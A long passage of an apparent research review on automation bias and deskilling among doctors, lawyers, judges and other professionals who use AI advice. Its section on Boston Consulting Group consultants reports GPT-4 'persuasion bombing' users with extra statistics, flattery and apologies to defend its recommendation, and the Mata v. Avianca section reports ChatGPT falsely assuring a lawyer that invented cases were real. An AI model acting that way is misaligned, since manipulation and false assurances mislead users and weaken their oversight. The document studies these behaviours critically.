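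Another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious by the time they read the cases again, which would lower both the number of cancers they caught and the number of false alarms. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the order of the readings could have contributed. Having half the readers start with AI would have controlled for order.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 eye fixations per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the missed cancers to this change in gaze. But a 6 per cent drop in fixations seems too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points in detection. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed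 them because the AI had not marked them.

Other evidence also suggests that experience protects people only partly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing what had influenced it. The researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. The rate of automation bias among the junior radiologists fell from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent with heatmaps, but the senior ones still went wrong in about one in six of the altered cases. There were only two radiologists at each level of experience, and because the heatmaps always came last, practice could account for some of the improvement.

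*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided. It also cites research in which trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often than specialists did. Trainees and non-specialists may also gain the most when the advice is right. Pesapane mentions another 2026 mammography study, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

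Experts are more prone to the opposite error. Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most likely to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate. The auditors who discounted evidence from an AI system in *Man Versus Machine* fit this pattern. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the average gain from GPT-4 was half a point among fully qualified physicians and 3 points among those still in specialist training. This difference is in the expected direction, but with about 25 people at each level, it could easily be due to chance.

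### A warning light for doubtful advice

If neither experience nor a 20-hour course is enough, the system could signal which advice to check. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposed that an AI system show how probable each of its outputs is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

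Their 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked through six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians, when they opened a recommendation, also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical test questions and a traffic light with a numerical rating for that recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or close to the 14 points by which planted errors had lowered scores in the team's previous trial.

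The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers planned to set the light. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would decide the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100 per cent
- green only if all three models were 100 per cent confident

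Suppose ChatGPT is right 90 per cent of the time, and the models rate one recommendation at 95, 90 and 70. The average is 85, which is below 90, so the light is red.

Such a light helps only if the checking models detect errors that the advising model missed. This was easier in the trial than it would be in practice, because researchers had planted the errors. GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, might well give a low rating to an error planted in its answer, but it would presumably give a higher rating to a mistake it had made itself. The other two models may make the same mistake if they were trained on similar text. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own errors.

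The light also has to not turn red when the advice is right. Suppose 5 recommendations in 100 are wrong, and the light turns red for 4 of them but also for 10 of the 95 right ones. A doctor would then see 14 red lights, only 4 of which marked an error. After a few weeks, the doctor might start ignoring the red lights. Orange could be even less useful, since it covers everything from a slightly above-average chance of error to near certainty.

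The reported gain is an average over cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the light also made physicians doubt some of the right recommendations. The researchers combined the light with the accuracy figure, so it is unclear whether both were necessary. When three models rate a recommendation poorly, a hospital could instead withhold it or have the models revise it before a physician sees it. The case for showing it with a red light is that the physician, who can examine the patient, may have information that the models lack.

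### When the doctor and the system disagree

Disagreement between a professional and an AI system can also serve as a warning. In a study of X-ray diagnosis, researchers recorded physicians reasoning aloud as they worked with a machine learning system. They used these recordings, the physicians' performance and their survey answers to develop a theory of "machine-induced reflection". Physicians who thought the system's view conflicted with their own reflected more critically, while those who thought it agreed reflected less deeply.

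The system therefore prompts reflection unintentionally. It doesn't ask questions, but a conflicting diagnosis gives the physician a reason to question their own. This works only when the two disagree. If the physician and the system make the same mistake, their agreement discourages the reflection that might have caught it. For example, someone reading a mammogram who is inclined to dismiss a faint shadow, and sees that the AI hasn't marked it either, has no disagreement to prompt a second look.

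A physician also needs to form their own view before they can notice that it conflicts with the AI's. Pesapane therefore tells trainees to form their reading before they open the AI's output, which he calls the easiest protection against anchoring. Everett and colleagues' results seem to favour the opposite order. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did at least as well overall as those who answered first, and they scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

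The two can be reconciled. GPT-4 was better at these cases than the physicians, so anything that drew them towards its answers would raise their scores on average. Committing to a view first should matter most when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues added no deliberate errors to its advice. The better order therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well the doctor can tell when it is. A trial that varied both the order and the accuracy of the advice could test this.

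### Law students and practising lawyers

Trials of AI in legal work have mostly tested students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students completed realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing which students had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most. *AI-Powered Lawyering* later tested newer tools, including one that bases its answers on legal sources, again with upper-level students.

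Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota then asked whether using AI stops students from learning to reason. Midwest Frontier AI describes their April 2026 trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, in which about 100 second- and third-year students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group had AI from the start, and the other could use it only for editing at the end. The tasks included drawing together legal materials, applying rules and revising an analysis.

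According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early did better later, even after they had lost access to it, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the simplest version of the worry that people who get answers from AI learn nothing. But the students may have gained a clearer understanding of these particular legal materials rather than a better ability to reason, and one trial cannot show the effects of years of such help. Schwarcz warns that using AI to revise an analysis carries risks. He adds that lawyers learn to ask follow-up questions and challenge answers, which should make them better at using AI than most people.

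Chien and Kim (2025), as summarised by AI World, studied 91 legal aid lawyers and assigned some of them to receive "concierge" support with AI tools. Those lawyers reported better results than the lawyers without the support. Because the results were self-reported, they would not reflect wrong answers that the lawyers accepted without noticing.

### Judges with and without training

The largest trial took place in Pakistan's courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT for the country's trial judges. It runs on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes for passages relevant to each question. Judges can open the passages it cites to check them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judiciary, to three groups:

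- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law
- 182 received only the general course

Two of the groups had the same tool but different courses, so this trial can isolate the effect of training, which the medical trials cannot. The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked the chatbot's output against its sources. They later used JudgeGPT about four times as much as judges who took the general course.

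Judges who took the targeted course also asked JudgeGPT for more help with improving and summarising text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify and more likely to contain invented material. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that about a fifth of all requests were for JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft the reasoning itself, and that training made judges more likely to decide for themselves and use the AI only to write up their reasons.

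The judges learned to ask for less of the advice that was likely to be wrong, whereas the course for Qazi and colleagues' physicians aimed to help them recognise wrong advice once they had received it. The judges' skill may be easier to teach. A judge who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph can quickly see whether the meaning has changed. However, a judge who stops asking legal questions also misses the correct answers.

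Courts with more trained JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. At the level of exposure in the median district, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Mehmood and colleagues also checked whether faster work had lowered quality. Appeals fell slightly. When a GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began, it rated the later opinions of judges with AI slightly better. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 70.6 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73.0 per cent), which suggests that the model was not simply favouring prose polished by GPT.

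These checks measure the quality of the writing better than the correctness of the decisions. The judges supplied the opinions themselves as part of their courses and may not have chosen typical ones. Whether the losing side appeals depends on whether it can afford to and thinks it could win, and a well-written judgment may discourage an appeal even when the decision is wrong. Mehmood and colleagues did not plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers, and could hardly have done so with real people's liberty and property at stake. If a judge accepted a mistaken reading of a statute and nobody appealed, the case would still count as resolved in these figures.

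## Field studies, court records and surveys of AI use at work

Most trials of AI advice last a few hours or weeks, and the professionals in them know that researchers will score their answers. Records of ordinary work can show what happens over months, when nobody is being tested. But researchers rarely control who uses AI at work, or what else changes at the same time.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

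During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether this rate changes when doctors work without AI after becoming used to it.

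In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a separate trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

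Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A before-and-after comparison can show that AI caused this fall only if nothing else that affects detection changed, and several things did. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and the centres had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations.

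A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The added patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues could not check the second possibility because they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

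The results with AI also don't fit well with the idea that doctors had only become worse at working alone. With AI, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Inattention may have lowered detection by more than the AI raised it, or something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference could also be chance.

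Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate of the five women dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the centres that started highest.

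*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes another published objection, that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it seems. The average number fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a drop of the same size.

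Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly use such systems become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. A doctor who has stopped concentrating could recover within days, without the retraining needed by someone who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

### What happened when the AI was removed

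*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, compared colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study covered 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

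| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly worse than before they first used it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

This is reassuring but does not contradict the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so both studies could be right if the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they relied on it too little for it to affect their unaided work. The Norwegian estimate is also imprecise enough to allow a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish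 one.

Practice could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors. On average, they had about 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, and would normally have improved in that time. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a decline caused by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling in clinical work.

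Reports from other hospital departments are more anecdotal. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed the introduction of AI in radiation oncology, where it helped staff plan cancer treatment. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, who work out how to deliver the right dose of radiation, to make a plan from scratch without AI. They took the result as a vivid sign of skills lost through disuse. The exercise was too small and informal to show how common the problem is, though it can suggest what to test.

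### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

The best recent evidence from another profession is a randomised trial, which avoids the problems of a before-and-after comparison. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, some with an AI drafting assistant and others without one.

In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026), independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90 days. At 90 days, the average lawyer with AI outscored roughly 65 per cent of lawyers without it. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, gained the most.

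At the end of the study, all the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. Those who had used AI for three months did better than those who hadn't, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations according to the newsletter The Signal. This suggests that using AI had not eroded their skills overall. The benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, with those who had used AI scoring 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used AI showed no average gain, and more of them did either well or badly.

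Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor warns young professionals about an "illusion of competence". This worry is reasonable because a junior whose AI-assisted drafts keep improving has little reason to suspect that their own judgement isn't improving.

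However, the evidence about juniors is limited. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, and seven of those had worked without AI, according to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Seven people are too few to show how widely junior lawyers' scores normally vary, so the split between good and bad results may be due to chance. Nordqvist reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part of the trial, and the other 42 may have differed from them.

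Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and six of the seven researchers work there. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI group was twice the size of the other partly to meet Google's targets for acquiring users. Random assignment and blind scoring limit how far Google's interests could affect the results. The trial gives no evidence that experienced lawyers lose skill in three months, and only weak evidence that juniors may fail to gain it.

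### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Juniors may have no skill to lose yet, but using AI could affect how well they learn. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the trial, describes them as mostly junior. Half had an AI assistant, and all took a quiz afterwards on what they had learned. Those with AI averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, a skill engineers need to supervise an AI.

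Some participants who used AI still learned the material. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write or debug the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the engineers who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious.

An experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students gives better evidence that the design of the help matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes how Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary chatbot and others an AI tutor that encouraged them to work on the problem themselves. Practice scores rose by 48 per cent with the chatbot and 127 per cent with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than students who had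 never had AI, but those who had used the tutor did not score lower. The tutor's guidance therefore prevented the harm, but it did not raise exam scores as much as practice scores.

Long-term records of professional skill are harder to find. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs of AI use gained slightly less in contest rating, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. The link was weaker, and could be due to chance, among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Those users may have used AI to support their practice instead of replacing it, but these are correlations and people differ in many other ways.

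In other jobs, what people learn from AI seems to last. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers whose AI assistant sometimes broke down. During the outages, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. A worker who is shown a good reply to a common complaint also learns that reply, but this works less well when each case needs a fresh judgement.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system without AI for more than ten years, the longest exposure on record. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Skills may well fade over ten years of disuse even if they don't over three months, which also limits the reassurance the patent trial can offer.

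In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested reflective questions in single sessions, and raises the possibility that professionals could come to depend on the questions themselves. An auditor who examines an assumption only when the software prompts them to may stop doing so when the software changes. Nobody has yet followed professionals for long enough to find out whether this happens.

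### When consultants questioned GPT-4

A study of staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gives reason to doubt that professionals can keep control by questioning an AI's advice, even if their skills fade slowly or not at all. The staff questioned the AI, which reverses the roles in the earlier experiments with reflective questions.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which researchers recorded 72 consultants as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The consultants sent 4,339 prompts, about 60 each. In many of these, they asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify its suggestions.

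GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation instead of reconsidering it. It first added more statistics and analysis to support the recommendation. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, praised the consultant's input and assured them of its care and effort, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement.

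GPT-4 should keep its answer if the consultant's objection is mistaken. But if it defends right and wrong answers in much the same way, the consultant learns almost nothing from the defence about whether the answer is right. Suppose that 80 per cent of its recommendations are sound, and that under questioning it defends 95 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. A recommendation it defends is then about 81 per cent likely to be sound, up from 80 per cent before the questioning. Yet the consultant, having read several pages of argument, may well feel much more certain.

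An LLM that backs down whenever a user objects is no easier to check, because it will abandon right answers too. In either case, the reply depends mostly on how the model handles objections and only slightly on whether the recommendation is correct. To check the recommendation, the consultant has to look outside the conversation, such as by recalculating a growth rate from the company's own accounts.

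The study describes what GPT-4 wrote, so the number of persuasive tactics in a conversation does not show how many consultants changed their minds or chose a worse brand because of them. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was not obviously wrong to defend its first recommendation. Newer models may respond differently to challenges. Accounts differ on the size of the study. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, perhaps because only 72 of a larger group tried to check GPT-4's output.

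The study undermines the assumption that people are in control because they ask the AI questions. A company that records how often its staff query the AI would learn little about whether they catch its mistakes. But one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, goes too far in concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", since a person can also oversee an AI by checking its sources, running a test or asking a colleague.

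The researchers recommend that staff check facts outside the chat and learn to recognise persuasive tactics. They also suggest using "judge agents", which are separate LLMs that criticise the original LLM's output. A judge agent has no earlier answer of its own that could bias its criticism, but it may miss the same errors as the original LLM.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have repeatedly given courts citations that an LLM invented, even though it takes only a minute or two to check in a legal database whether a case exists.

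The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York issued in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got the decisions from ChatGPT.

Schwartz had asked the right questions about the cases, but he put them to ChatGPT, the system that had made the mistake. When he asked whether one case, *Varghese*, was real, ChatGPT said it was. When he asked whether the others were fake, it said they were real and that he could find them in reputable legal databases.

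The judge, Kevin Castel, fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He objected that the lawyers failed to check their citations and, above all, that they stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. The ruling is unusually informative because it reproduces parts of the conversation with ChatGPT. Most filings show only the bad citation, not what the lawyer did to verify it.

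Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it listed hundreds of decisions from many countries. A large share involved people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers' errors.

A count of court filings with invented citations does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI. A thousand known failures would be 1 per cent of 100,000 such filings but only 0.01 per cent of 10 million. The count is also incomplete, because some invented citations go unnoticed and lawyers withdraw others before a judge comments on them. A rising count could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting invented citations.

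Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to prove. If an LLM cites a real case but misstates the ruling, someone has to read the case to notice, and two lawyers may disagree about whether the summary was wrong. Court records therefore show that some professionals skip even a quick, decisive check when a mistake could lose them money and damage their reputation, but they provide little evidence of how well lawyers catch subtler mistakes.

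### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Failures are more likely to leave a public record than mistakes that an AI prevents. To find prevented mistakes, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without AI, as they did at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi.

Penda built a tool called AI Consult on top of OpenAI's GPT-4o. At set points in a visit, it automatically checks the clinician's notes and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible improvement and red for a serious safety concern. The clinician must look at a red warning but still makes the decision.

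*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from Penda and OpenAI randomly gave some clinicians access to the AI Consult tool and compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

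AI Consult avoids some of the problems of other designs because clinicians form their own view before they see any advice, and the tool usually does not interrupt them. A wrong warning can still mislead them, as in the planted-error trials. But if the tool misses a problem, they are roughly where they would have been without AI, unless they have come to treat a green signal as proof that nothing is wrong.

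When the tool was first installed, clinicians often left its red warnings unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool and gave clinicians feedback on how they used it. After that, about 20 per cent of their visits ended with an unresolved red warning, compared with about 40 per cent among clinicians who could not see the warnings.

The results also hint that clinicians learned from AI Consult. Among those who had it, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from about 45 to about 35 per cent during the study. They may have begun to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them, which would be the opposite of deskilling. But they may also have learned to write fuller notes, which trigger fewer warnings. Only a period without the tool could show whether their own judgement had improved.

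The same doubt applies to the main result, because the reviewing physicians judged written records rather than the care itself. A tool that prompts someone to record a patient's temperature can make the visit look better even if the treatment stays the same. About 3.8 per cent of patients with AI-supported clinicians later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a good result.

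Budzyń and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised colonoscopy trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that part of this gain is illusory, because doctors may have been less attentive than usual on the days without AI. If so, the trials correctly measure the difference between days with and without AI, but overstate what a hospital would gain by introducing it.

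### What professionals report about themselves

Surveys reach many more workplaces than trials do. Lenharo cites one from 2026 in which 70 per cent of American nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey about doctors who guide ambulance crews remotely, respondents feared that these doctors would stop trusting their own experience and feel helpless if the system failed. Some worried instead that too many suggestions would distract them.

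These answers show what health workers fear, but don't establish that the danger is real. Respondents may have become afraid after reading about the Polish study, for instance. Their concern still matters to a hospital that wants staff to use AI, and it may lead some staff to practise without AI.

Managers' reports are also limited because they describe other people. In June 2026, BCG surveyed more than 70 senior executives, and half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). They named judgement and problem framing among the skills declining fastest. This resembles the loss of practical wisdom that some management researchers have predicted. But executives seldom see staff work without AI, and BCG sells advice on managing this kind of change.

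*Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports two examples from interviews with recruiters. A junior recruiter was trying to build up her abilities without ChatGPT in case she lost access to her account, which may reflect only a lack of confidence. A more senior recruiter said his team had used an AI-generated scheme for scoring job applicants without reviewing it, and had ranked candidates inappropriately as a result.

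*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is the most detailed survey of how people think while using AI. It collected 936 examples of real tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with generative AI, which they all used at least once a week. For most kinds of thinking, such as analysing information or combining ideas, the workers reported in a large majority of answers that they used less effort than the same task would have taken without AI.

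In the survey, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Confidence in the AI may make people think less, but people may also trust it more on easy tasks, which need less thought to begin with. Work Shift, a publication about education and employment, concludes from the survey that workers should reason on their own before they consult AI, but only an experiment could show whether that helps.

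Less effort may not be a loss if people have only offloaded routine work such as formatting. Lee and colleagues found that some of the work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from writing to fitting the AI's text to the task. People can hardly report how well they verify, because they don't know about the errors they missed.

Self-reports of skill may also be too low or too high. People who worry about deskilling may blame AI for an ordinary bad day. Others may have lost an ability without noticing, because they have no occasion to use it while the system works. If someone had surveyed the accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study a month before they lost their software, many might have said in good faith that they still knew how to do the work.

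## Pooled evidence on people and AI deciding together

Experiments on over-reliance measure how often people accept wrong advice. Employers usually face the broader question of whether to leave a decision to their staff, give it to an AI system, or have the two decide together. To answer it, researchers have to measure how well the person, the AI and the pair each perform on the same task.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes, which are comparisons expressed on a common scale, from 106 experiments on human-AI combinations published between January 2020 and June 2023. They use two standards of success. Augmentation means that people do better with AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

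On average, the experiments showed augmentation (people with AI did better than people alone) but not synergy (they did not do better than both people alone and AI alone). Both effects are measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The average g was 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a diagnostic test with a standard deviation of 10 points, these averages would put doctors with AI 6.4 points above doctors without it, and 2.3 points below the doctors alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher.

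The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers find out only after the test whether the person or the AI did better alone, and the higher of two scores is more likely to be partly luck. An employer has to choose between them in advance and may choose wrongly. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and suggests randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

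The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

### Deciding, creating and who is better alone

Task type explained part of the variation. The average g for synergy was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Auditors do both kinds of work, but over-reliance matters most when they decide whether to accept or reject a valuation.

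The other important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians who used it, which fits the second pattern.

One team had run the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each:

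| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Someone who is better than the AI can ignore it and do no worse than they would alone, while someone who is worse has to set aside their own judgement repeatedly just to match it. But that can't explain the bird result, because the pair could only reach 90 per cent if people recognised many of the AI's errors and also learned something from its right answers.

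Two features that designers often add made no significant difference to synergy: explanations, and a statement of how confident the AI is.

### Experiments in which nobody learns the answer

Participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback on the outcome.

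The average g for synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger, Burton and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. For example, a doctor who learns the true diagnosis each time can discover that the program's explanations sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

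This hypothesis is promising, but little evidence supports it. Only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both feedback and explanations, and their average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the three studies with available decision-by-decision data, participants moved closer to a better-performing AI over time if they had the information to notice that it was better. This learning can bring a pair up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

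### Studies of generative AI

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers older systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describe the automated successor they have since built for generative AI. AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

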